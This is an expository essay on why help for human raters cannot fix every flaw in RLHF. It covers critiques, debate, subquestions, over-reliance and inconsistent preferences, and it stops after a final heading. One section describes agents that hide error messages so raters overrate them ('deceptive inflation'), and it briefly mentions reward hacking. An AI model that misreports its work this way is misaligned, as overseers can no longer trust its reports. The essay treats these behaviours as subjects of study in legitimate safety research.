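# Limits of Human Feedback That Helping the Raters Cannot Repair

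## How do human ratings train a model, and what help can raters get?

A large language model first learns to predict text, most of it from the internet. It can then continue almost any document, but it does not yet answer questions well. Nobody knows how to write a formula for answering questions well, so developers show people, called raters, two of the model's answers, ask which is better, and train the model to produce more answers like the ones the raters choose. Training a system on judgments of which outputs are better, instead of on a hand-written objective, is called preference learning. The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe as the central method for fine-tuning leading language models.

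Raters make mistakes, especially on long or hard tasks. They skim, miss a wrong dosage because they are not doctors, or do not realize that a cited court case does not exist. One response is to give them AI assistants that look things up and point out errors. A good enough assistant should fix bad ratings that come from not knowing something, but other bad ratings may have little to do with knowledge. Telling the two kinds apart requires knowing what happens to a rating after a rater gives it.

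### From a rating to a trained model

RLHF has three steps. Developers first collect ratings, typically choices between two answers to the same prompt. They then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score meant to predict how raters would judge it. The reward model is usually a language model altered to output a single score instead of text. Finally, the original model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person reads most of these answers, so the reward model's errors about how raters would judge them affect training uncorrected.

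The second step needs some rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A and B have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A lead of 1 raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If the current scores put A ahead by 1 and the rater picks A, the error (the negative logarithm of the probability) is about 0.31. If the rater picks B, the error is about 1.31, and the algorithm changes the scores more than it would have if the rater had picked A.

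Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 7 has no meaning by itself. The differences must also add up. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2, and raters should choose A over C 88% of the time. The formula cannot represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference learning methods, note that people violate both conditions in practice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, recommends treating the formula as a local approximation that is useful because it gives a simple error to minimise.

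Anyone who uses the formula assumes that each answer has one stable score and that departures from it are noise. But a 73% preference for A could come from a hundred raters who all lean mildly towards A, each picking it about three times in four, or from 73 raters who always choose A and 27 who always choose B, for reasons they could explain. The formula gives A the same lead of 1 in both cases. As Casper and colleagues point out, standard methods treat differences between raters as noise, so the majority's preference prevails.

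The third step can make that win lopsided. Developers subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts from its starting point, because without it models often end up writing nonsense. Raheja and Pochhi give the ideal result of training with this penalty, in which each answer's starting probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 1$, a lead of 1 makes A about 2.7 times likelier relative to B than before. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. An answer that raters preferred 73% of the time can become the one the model almost always gives. Newer methods such as direct preference optimization skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly, but they still use the Bradley-Terry formula and rely on its assumptions.

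### Subquestions, critiques and debate

The reward model learns what raters approve of, so an answer that only looks good to them earns the same reward as one that is good. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) gives this as the reason for using AI to help with the rating itself.

Suppose a rater must choose between two AI-written summaries of a 300-page report that consultants wrote for a city council on a proposed tram line. Summary A reads smoothly and says the line will pay for itself in twelve years. Summary B is clumsy but mentions that this holds only if passenger numbers rise by a third, a condition the consultants put in an appendix. The rater has ten minutes, has not read the report, and picks A.

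One remedy is to break the judgment into subquestions, smaller questions that help the rater answer the larger one. The idea comes from amplification, which *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed for tasks too big for one person to judge. A person splits a question up, copies of an AI answer the parts, and the person combines the answers. Here the rater might ask what payback period the report gives, what that figure depends on, and whether either summary leaves the condition out. Each answer requires only a few pages of the report. According to *reflections on the feasibility of scalable oversight*, OpenAI has done something close to this with whole books, having people judge a model's summary of a long text by reading the model's summaries of its shorter sections. The weak point is the list of questions, because a rater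 who doesn't think to ask about assumptions won't find out about the appendix.

A critique, which is a written statement of a flaw in an output, puts less of that burden on the rater. Here, the critique is that Summary A omits the passenger condition on page 271, so the rater can turn to that page and check. Checking a flaw that someone has pointed out should be much easier than finding it. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites a supporting experiment in which model-written critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries, though results across tasks are more mixed.

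Critiques can also be wrong, or accurate but irrelevant, for example if page 271 concerns a route that the council has already dropped. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) treats debate as the natural extension of critiques when raters cannot judge them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game between two AIs. Each AI states an answer, then they take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

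In the tram case, the AI arguing for Summary B points out the missing condition. Its opponent replies that the condition hardly matters because the city already forecasts 40% growth in passengers. The first AI then quotes the forecast, which assumes that the tram line exists, so the rater has to check only one sentence instead of 300 pages.

The debate follows only one of the many lines of argument the two sides could have taken, and it depends on each side choosing its strongest reply. Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They show that, in an idealised version with perfect play, a judge limited to quick checks can settle far harder problems than it could by checking proposed answers directly. They say that whether human judges are good enough is an empirical question. One of their worries is that a judge who already believes something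 false may keep believing it, whatever the other side argues.

All three kinds of help bring facts to the rater's attention, but they do not settle how much weight a misleading omission should get relative to clear prose. Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two transit designs. They split the choice into questions about cost, usefulness and risk, and observe that combining the answers still takes value judgments, such as which risks are acceptable. They hope the AI will learn these judgments from the person along the way.

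### Assisted rating as one step of amplification

In amplification, a person H works with several copies of an AI system X, and the team is written Amplify^H(X). H asks the subquestions and decides what to make of the replies, which is where those value judgments enter. X learns from the team's answers, the improved X makes the team a little better, and the process repeats.

Ordinary RLHF learns a reward from H alone. When H has an assistant, X, RLHF learns a reward from the team they form, Amplify^H(X), and this is one turn of the loop. Christiano and colleagues trained X to imitate the team's answers in their experiments, but expected that many important applications would learn a reward function from the team and train X to maximise it. Unassisted RLHF is the limiting case in which X is untrained and returns gibberish, so the team is no better than H.

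*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes nearly the same method, but starts with plain reward modeling from human feedback and then uses each trained agent to help the person evaluate the next one. To train a system that writes novels, for instance, the person would rely on assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. The paper calls this recursive reward modeling and classes it as an instance of iterated amplification. The match is loose in one respect, since helping to evaluate a novel is a different task from writing one, whereas in the 2018 amplification experiments X answered both the main questions and the subquestions.

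The only standard for a good answer in this loop is the one H applies when putting the pieces together. More turns let H consider more facts, but if H's standard is faulty, the later systems will apply the same faulty standard with better information. The early experiments could not have revealed this problem because they used five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a hand-coded program in place of H. Leike and colleagues explicitly leave aside whose preferences an agent should follow and how to combine different people's preferences.

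### What would be left if raters knew everything?

One way to separate these matters is to imagine the help working perfectly. A fully informed rater is an imagined person who knows and attends to every relevant fact but whose values are unchanged. Relevant facts include what follows from the material as well as what is printed in it, so a fully informed rater of computer code knows about the security hole on line 400 even if no human reader would spot it. If a real rater would correct a rating after being shown a missing or overlooked fact, the fault was an information gap. The choice of Summary A was probably a fault of this kind. If the ratings still have faults once every such gap is closed, better assistants of this kind will not repair them.

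Even a rater who knows everything in the tram report might favour whichever summary comes first on the screen, or choose differently on Tuesday than on Monday. These preferences are inconsistent, and no fact about trams would resolve them. A second rater with the same knowledge might disagree with the first because one thinks a council needs a short, readable page and the other thinks leaving out a risk is unforgivable. An assistant that writes thousands of critiques about financial risk might gradually teach both raters to care more about it without telling them anything false, in which case their values are influenceable. The instructions might also ask which summary is clearer when the council needed the one that would lead to a better decision. The goal would then be misspecified even if the raters answered the question perfectly.

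The thesis to test is that these four problems (inconsistent preferences, disagreement, values the AI can change, and misspecified goals) remain even when raters have full information. This could be too strong, because people who seem to differ in values sometimes differ about what will happen, and a rater who wavers may reach a stable view after thinking it through. The thesis could also be incomplete, since a reward model can go wrong even when every rating is right. Some philosophers also doubt that there is a definite answer to what a person would want with full information. If there isn't, the test itself is flawed.

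### A different way to sort the problems

Casper and colleagues drew the best-known distinction between problems that can and cannot be repaired. They list 23 problems with RLHF and call 13 tractable, meaning that better methods could address them within RLHF. They call the other 10 fundamental, meaning that people can reduce them but would need a method that is no longer a form of RLHF to overcome them. They say the distinction is not sharp. It also differs from one based on whether a fully informed rater would solve the problem.

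| Problem | Casper and colleagues | Left over with fully informed raters? |
|---|---|---|
| Raters make careless mistakes | Tractable | No |
| Raters cannot see everything relevant | Tractable | No |
| Raters cannot judge very hard tasks | Fundamental | No |
| Models mislead raters about the facts | Fundamental | No |
| Some raters have harmful opinions | Tractable | Yes, unless the opinion rests on a factual error |
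| One person's values do not fit a reward function | Fundamental | Possibly |
| One reward function cannot represent a diverse society | Fundamental | Yes, wherever informed people still disagree |

The third and fourth rows are failures of knowledge, but Casper and colleagues still count them as fundamental because human intelligence is limited. They argue that people can give poor feedback on hard tasks even with perfect information and plenty of time, and they cite a study in which raters with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. "Perfect information" there means having the whole text available. The fully informed rater also knows where the errors are, so the same failure counts as an information gap under this test. The limits of human intelligence are still a sound reason to doubt that real raters will ever get close to the imagined one.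 Casper and colleagues also doubt that AI assistance can be a complete solution, because someone first has to make sure that the assistant is itself aligned.

Casper and colleagues consider raters' harmful opinions a tractable problem because developers can select and train raters better. Doing so would change the ratings. But a developer who drops raters for their opinions has already decided which opinions are harmful, and a rater who knows every relevant fact may still hold one of those opinions.

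## Which rating errors do subquestions and critiques remove?

To test whether an assistant makes ratings more accurate, researchers need to know which ratings are right. Most choose tasks with known answers, or plant errors and count how many the raters find. On these tasks, raters often do better with help, though the gains are modest and some kinds of help make them do worse.

### Finding flaws

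OpenAI ran two of the early experiments. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. They asked raters to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Half of the raters also saw up to eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

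In this experiment by Saunders and colleagues, critiques led raters to find about 50% more flaws. On model-written summaries, raters found something wrong 54% of the time alone and 78% of the time with critiques, and their average score fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The lower score isn't necessarily more accurate, since eight critiques can make a sound summary look bad. So Saunders and colleagues also had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot, and record what the flaw was. Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques. The people who wrote these summaries considered 71% of the assisted raters' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted raters', so the extra finds were not mostly false alarms.

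Even with help, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws. One possible reason is that models don't put into words every problem they can detect, so a model can score an answer correctly and still give the rater nothing to check. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models recognised a bad answer with how well they explained what was wrong with it, and found no clear sign that the gap narrowed as models got larger.

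In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques of code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code by ChatGPT and described each one, and the researchers scored critiques against these descriptions. The human reviewers came from the same pool that supplied ChatGPT's training ratings. They reported a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example, but CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless, so information gaps do reach the data that models learn from.

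CriticGPT's critiques sometimes included bugs that did not exist. When contractors edited these critiques, they caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They often deleted comments and less often added their own, so they mostly contributed by filtering.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critique helps a judge. Weaker AI models, rather than people, judged stronger models' solutions to programming problems and abstract grid puzzles. The judge received the solver's solution and its defence of that solution, either alone or with a critic's arguments. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight. Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions.

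In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was about as good as the judge at telling right from wrong, and the judge tended to repeat its opinion without checking it. Elasky and colleagues say that five pairings are too few to establish a law, but it is plausible that for people, too, a critique helps if the critic knows something the rater doesn't and the rater checks it.

### When the assistant is wrong

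An assistant that knows more than the rater will still sometimes be wrong. Google DeepMind researchers studied this case in *Human-AI Complementarity*, where people judged whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. An AI fact-checker that searched the web, picked out quotations and gave a verdict was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote among several raters.

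Despite those figures, giving people the sentences the AI was least sure of was more accurate than leaving the whole job to the AI. The researchers had the AI fact-checker judge each sentence 50 times and treated the share of verdicts that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority 71.3%. When people decided those sentences and the AI decided the rest, accuracy rose to 89.3%.

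The researchers then varied how much of the fact-checker's work raters could see. On the 280 hard sentences, individual raters were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% when they saw only the search results and quotations. With this evidence, raters did better than without help on sentences the AI had judged correctly (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse on those it had judged wrongly (64.0% against 61.5%).

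Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better where the AI was right, at 84% to 86%. But they did worse than raters with no help where the AI was wrong, and overall they gained nothing measurable. This is over-reliance, in which people accept a wrong verdict on a sentence they might have judged correctly by themselves.

When people saw quotations but no verdicts, they and the fact-checker together reached 91.3%. Practice may explain part of the last two points, because that round was open to people who had already taken part. In a later round, unassisted raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set and the quotations made no measurable difference, so some information gaps evidently close with experience. Seeing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate in that round.

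Other studies suggest that this was a favourable case. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), AI suggestions raised accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Participants adopted 61% of the wrong suggestions. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on safety-related tasks in six domains. Assisted raters corrected the AI's errors less often, even when they became more accurate overall. On average, combining human and AI judgments improved little on the better of the two alone.

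Raters may accept a wrong suggestion because correcting it takes effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People let more errors through when they had to correct each error they flagged. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. These errors still count as information gaps, since people would presumably have changed the figure if someone had pointed to the right cell in the table. But another AI suggestion wouldn't necessarily close the gap, because people might accept that one without checking it either.

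Over-reliance also changes the kind of error in the reward model's training data. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work showing that unaided labellers make fairly random errors, while people who start from AI suggestions make more systematic ones. A reward model can average out random errors if it has enough ratings, but it learns the systematic ones.

### Subquestions

Researchers have tested subquestions less than critiques. The book-summary work described earlier spared people much of the reading, but they depended on what the section summaries included.

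In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested subquestions directly. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants saw GPT-4's answers with explanations, and knew that such answers were right most of the time (75%). They then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of subquestions that GPT-4 had written for checking its answer.

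Participants who had GPT-4's lists of subquestions were right 73% of the time, and participants without them were right 74% of the time. Accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%. The lists didn't improve accuracy even though some of the subquestions seem ideal. For example, one task was to choose the better Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral, and the options differed in a single word. The first question on GPT-4's list was what that word means, which anyone can look up in a dictionary.

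The lists of subquestions may have been the problem. Experts thought that only about 40% of the subquestions were likely to guide a non-expert's research productively, so the experiment mostly tested mediocre ones. Good subquestions might do better, but someone has to identify them, and non-experts are badly placed to do so.

Looking things up also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, an effect that better lists might not prevent. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A participant who found support for one step of the explanation may have taken it as support for the conclusion. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them outscored all 106 participants in the main experiment, though a group of ten is too small to show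 much.

In a separate experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people discuss similar questions with an older model that was right 75% of the time. The participants' final answers were 71% correct. Some participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers, which made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but not overall. In the published version, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) stress that these results apply only to the simple methods they tried, not to AI assistance in general.

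They also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people using an AI had beaten both people alone and the AI alone. They suggest that people probably did well partly by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the AI when they didn't. That strategy works as long as the person and the AI can each answer questions that the other can't. As the AI becomes able to answer nearly everything the person can, the person ends up simply deferring to it.

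### Debate

Debate also centers on arguments for both sides, and the clearest recent evidence that it can help people comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Across five experiments, the researchers asked 507 people about little-known developments in science and technology. Each person first chose which of two statements was true. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half began with a mistaken view of the general topic.

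People were right 57.6% of the time after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, up from 41.3% before. Accuracy barely changed when a single AI argued for one statement and answered people's questions (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Irving and colleagues had worried that judges would cling to false beliefs whatever the other side argued, but the debate result suggests that many don't. People were still far from reliable after the debate, since guessing would have scored 50%. Votes weighted by confidence reached 65.3% accuracy, while discussion among the judges did not raise accuracy further.

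The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Developers who replace human raters with AI ones can't assume that a protocol that helps humans will also help the AI.

People don't always benefit either. The Google DeepMind fact-checking study included a simple debate, in which raters saw a case for each verdict. These raters did not over-rely on the AI, but they were no more accurate than raters without help. The debate gave them about twice as much to read as the next longest condition, and they may have ignored much of it. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that changes in argumentative style also shifted people's verdicts, by 8.6 percentage points on average.

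A long exchange may not be necessary. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave most of the benefit and that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Rebuttals may help more during training, when a model adapts to its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an AI judge supplied the reward. When that judge was weakened, adding a rebuttal brought accuracy almost to the level a stronger judge achieved without one.

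### Seeing only part of the work

In all these experiments, the rater could in principle look at the whole answer. Raters are less able to do this with AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer and leave the rater with a report or a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses RLHF under partial observation, where raters see only part of what the system did. In one example, an agent installs software by running a series of commands, but the rater sees only the log file.

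Suppose nine out of ten runs with a clean log end in a working installation. A rater who knows this is right to score clean logs highly. But an agent can also produce a clean log by hiding its error messages. Training on the ratings makes clean logs more common, whether or not more installations succeed, and the nine-in-ten figure stops being true. Behavior that makes raters overestimate an agent's performance is called deceptive inflation.

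Raters can also underestimate an agent. Suppose a rater prefers short logs but can't tell from one whether the installation worked. An agent trained on this rater's scores may produce a long log anyway, wasting effort to prove that it succeeded. This is called overjustification.

In both cases the rater may be reasoning well from a log that leaves things out, so this is the error that more information most clearly repairs. If the rater could see whether the software runs, the agent would gain nothing by hiding error messages, and the long log would be unnecessary. An assistant could check this and report the result, but it would need access to the computer, because a critic that reads only the log can't see what the log omits either.

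### Mistakes that repeat

A rater can also see all the relevant information and still make the same mistake every time. This is a particular problem for debate, where the verdict can depend on the rater's answers to a few small questions. If the rater's mistakes are random, asking each question several times and taking the majority answer corrects most of them. But repeating a question won't correct an answer that is wrong because the rater misunderstands a legal term.

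Researchers at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, have asked how many of these systematic errors a debate could tolerate. They write $H(x)$ for the person's answer to a question $x$, and assume that the person is wrong on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions drawn from some distribution $\mu$:

$$P_{x \sim \mu}\big(H(x) \text{ is wrong}\big) \le \varepsilon$$

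Nobody knows which of the person's answers are wrong. In the proposed protocol, an AI called Alice argues that a statement is true and an AI called Bob tries to refute it. Bob may replace some of the person's answers with any others, as long as the affected questions make up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$. If both sides play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive that many errors, wherever they fell. In the tram example, an argument with several independent supports would have a better chance than one that rests on a single reading of one clause, which would probably fail.

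Much depends on the choice of $\mu$. A low error rate on everyday questions doesn't make a debate safe, because skilled debaters may end up asking strange questions that rarely arise elsewhere. Suppose that a person is wrong on 1% of everyday questions. If a debate depended on 20 such questions picked at random, all 20 answers would be right about 82% of the time ($0.99^{20}$), but most of the strange questions could be among the 1% that the person gets wrong. Developers can instead measure errors on the questions that trained debaters ask, which they can take from the debates, but they still have to assume that people answer most of those correctly.

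A reader of the UK AISI proposal asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ when many of the questions have no known answers. The same reader worried that Bob could overwrite every answer relevant to one claim, since those answers would cover only a tiny fraction of all possible questions. One reply was that teams of experts with more time could sometimes supply better answers for comparison. Another was to raise $\varepsilon$ until the debates stop producing useful work, then lower it a little. This would show developers how much error they can tolerate while keeping the debates useful, which may be less than they need to tolerate.

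### What counted as the right answer

Every experiment that showed raters becoming more accurate needed a reference answer, and the researchers got theirs from several places.

| Study | What people or models judged | Where the right answer came from |
|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Flaws in summaries | The person who planted the flaw |
| McAleese and colleagues | Bugs in code | The contractor who inserted or first caught the bug |
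| *Human-AI Complementarity* | Factual accuracy of sentences | A separate set of high-quality human raters |
| Carro and colleagues | Pairs of statements about science and technology | The researchers who wrote the pairs |
| Elasky and colleagues | Solutions to code and grid problems | Test cases and hidden solutions |

People supplied most of these answers, so some may be wrong, but none depended on what the rater wanted. For example, two raters who disagree about whether florid prose is good can still find the same bug.

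In RLHF, raters usually judge which of two answers is better overall, and the experiments provide much less evidence about that judgment. Saunders and colleagues first tried a task based on comparisons but found it harder to work with, so they had raters look for flaws instead. They also recorded overall scores but had no reference answers to check them against. Most of the extra flaws that assisted raters found were minor. A small omission that the rater had missed should perhaps lower a summary's score, but there is no answer key for how much.

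When there is no reference answer, researchers could measure whether raters agree. McAleese and colleagues found that people comparing critiques agreed more when they had a description of a known bug, so shared information can raise agreement. A shared mistake can raise it too, and Beck and colleagues point out that agreement may overstate the quality of labels when everyone has seen the same AI suggestion.

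Another option is to ask whether the rater stands by the new rating. A rater might score the two tram summaries, read a critique and the best reply to it, and then score them again. This comes close to testing directly for an information gap. The evidence is mixed on whether confident raters are more likely to be right. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, people who were very confident after a debate were right more often than the rest, but in those by Recchia and colleagues, research made people more confident in wrong answers. On subjective tasks, an AI's suggestion can also shift the labels people give, and a rater whose preferences have shifted may stand by the new rating just as firmly.

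Dividing the judgment may be the most workable approach. Researchers can use the consultants' report to test whether an assistant correctly reports that Summary A omits the condition on passenger numbers. The rater then decides how much the omission matters. The test shows whether the assistant is reliable on facts, but not whether the final rating is right.

*Human-AI Complementarity* cites moral reasoning as an area that may lack good reference answers, and argues that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. On that view, the rater's own informed choice is the reference answer. But that works only if the rater would make the same choice each time when given the same facts.

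## Would a fully informed person give consistent ratings?

Suppose a rater scores the same answer 80 out of 100 on Monday and 40 on Thursday. The rater may have missed a paragraph on Thursday, in which case pointing it out would fix the rating. But the rater may have read every word both times, and thought mostly about the answer's friendly tone on Monday and its length on Thursday. Psychologists call this a constructed preference, one that a person forms on the spot from whatever stands out. Or the rater may have had no opinion on either day and entered a number because the form required one. Survey researchers call this a non-attitude.

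A slip of attention is an ordinary information gap. Information can also improve a constructed preference if the rater overlooked something, such as a factual mistake in the friendly answer. But if the rater already knew about the tone and the length, they still have to decide how much each should count. A rater with no opinion may form one on learning that the answer recommends the wrong dosage, but there may be nothing to learn about a routine greeting.

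### Conflicting scores in real ratings

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two datasets for people who had contradicted themselves. In PRISM, people chatted with language models and scored the replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests to an AI were. The researchers used software that measures how close two texts are in meaning to find pairs of similar items scored by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

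By that standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The median rater gave conflicting scores to 56% of their similar pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. The PRISM rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted, and was 55% in a check that drew on a much larger pool.

Some of these people may not have contradicted themselves. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical replies, and a rater can reasonably give different replies different scores. In PluriHarms, nobody scored the same request twice, so the researchers used a looser standard of similarity, which gave them seven pairs of requests. Four of those pairs differ in ways that ought to matter. In one, the first request is about how a school records pupils' grades and the second is about what personal details the school keeps.

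The cleanest evidence is 44 cases in PRISM where one person scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt more than once. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average gap of 35. One person gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by hand. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, including the greeting, and 14 to be constructed preferences. In one of the 14, a rater gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like confusion or carelessness, as when someone gave 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's question. In the last case, the rater seemed to have a real but unsettled opinion about whether an AI should agree with a political statement.

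These proportions depend on the researchers' judgment, because nobody knows what the raters were thinking. The researchers sorted cases partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so they were always likely to label greetings as non-attitudes. They would give the same label to conflicting scores from a person who finds a chirpy greeting pleasant one day and irritating the next. They also looked only at conflicting scores, so the 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

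The PluriHarms data are better for testing the effect of wording. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the seven pairs to be the same request in different words. A person's two scores for such a pair differed by no more than 15 points 71% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximise a reactor's power by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

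The difference in scores could easily come from an information gap, though Ghafouri and colleagues call it a constructed preference because only the wording of the requests differed. Reactors use boron to slow the chain reaction, and a rater who doesn't know that might mistake the second request for a question about efficiency. The researchers themselves say that people without the relevant expertise may be unable to judge technical requests. If an assistant explained that both requests are for the same dangerous thing, the rater would probably change one of the scores.

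More raters would help with some of these swings but not with others. Another of the three pairs concerned reverse-engineering an app to find security flaws. In that pair, 22% of raters scored the two versions more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost equal (48 and 49), so the individual swings cancelled out. For the reactor pair, the averages were 80 and 65. A reward model trained on those scores would learn that one wording is less harmful, however many people had rated the pair.

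### Were the raters just not paying attention?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation that people who rate hundreds of items get bored. They report that the conflicts persist among raters who pass attention checks and score unambiguous items consistently, and that the conflicts depend on wording and content, which random carelessness would not explain.

The third pair of equivalent requests gives this reply some support. The pair was two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, and only 5% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart, compared with 24% for the reactor pair. Raters clicking at random would have scored both pairs inconsistently. Still, raters who skim are more likely to misread a dense technical request than a simple question, so inattention could account for part of the difference.

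Developers might hope to solve the problem by dropping inconsistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues tested what this would do to harm verdicts, using a different measure of inconsistency. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and checked whether each person's scores within a theme were more alike than a random selection of that person's scores:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's scores within a theme}}{\text{variance expected in a random group of the same size}}$$

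A value near 1 means that the theme made no difference to how closely the scores agreed. Most raters averaged below 1. The researchers simulated panels of five raters, about as many as real projects often use. When they removed the less consistent half of all raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so removing the others makes the verdicts stricter.

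Removing inconsistent raters may not make the ratings better. Suppose a random group of a rater's scores has a variance of 1,000. If the rater gives five requests about animal cruelty 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90, the variance is 50 and the inconsistency is 50/1,000, or 0.05. If the scores are 10, 30, 60, 80 and 95, the variance is 980 and the inconsistency is 0.98, about the same as for random scores. But the second set could come from someone who carefully gave the mildest request 10 and the most gruesome one 95. Removing that rater would lose a good judge of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters improves a reward model. They also found no demographic, political or psychological trait that predicted inconsistency well enough for developers to screen people in advance.

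### How a question shapes its answer

Survey researchers encountered these problems long before language models existed. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who were asked the same political question months apart gave effectively random answers. In later surveys, offering "I don't know" as an option greatly changed the results. Many people had evidently been answering to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

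People who do have views can still reverse them when the form of the question changes. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between two bets and also to put a price on each. One bet offered a good chance of a small prize and the other a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the likely small prize but put a higher price on the unlikely large one. People seem to focus more on the size of the prize when they name a price and more on the chance of winning when they choose. A rater might likewise choose a cautious answer over a bold one when they appear side by side, but give the bold answer a higher score when each appears alone. Developers would then reward different answers depending on which form of question they used.

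Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1981 work on framing effects showed that people also choose differently depending on whether a question presents the same outcome as a gain or a loss. In a standard example, a treatment with a 90% survival rate sounds better than one with a 10% mortality rate.

A fully informed rater would know that the survival and mortality figures describe the same treatment, and could see that approving it under one description and rejecting it under the other is a contradiction. But knowing this doesn't tell the rater which answer to change. The rater might decide that the word "mortality" had caused needless alarm, or that "survival" had hidden a serious risk.

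Not all variation in ratings needs correcting. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks answer A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for it, and that training on such choices can be reasonable. The Bradley-Terry formula handles this case well, but it does not distinguish this person from someone who has no preference or someone whose choices follow the order of the answers on the screen.

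### What people do when they see the contradiction

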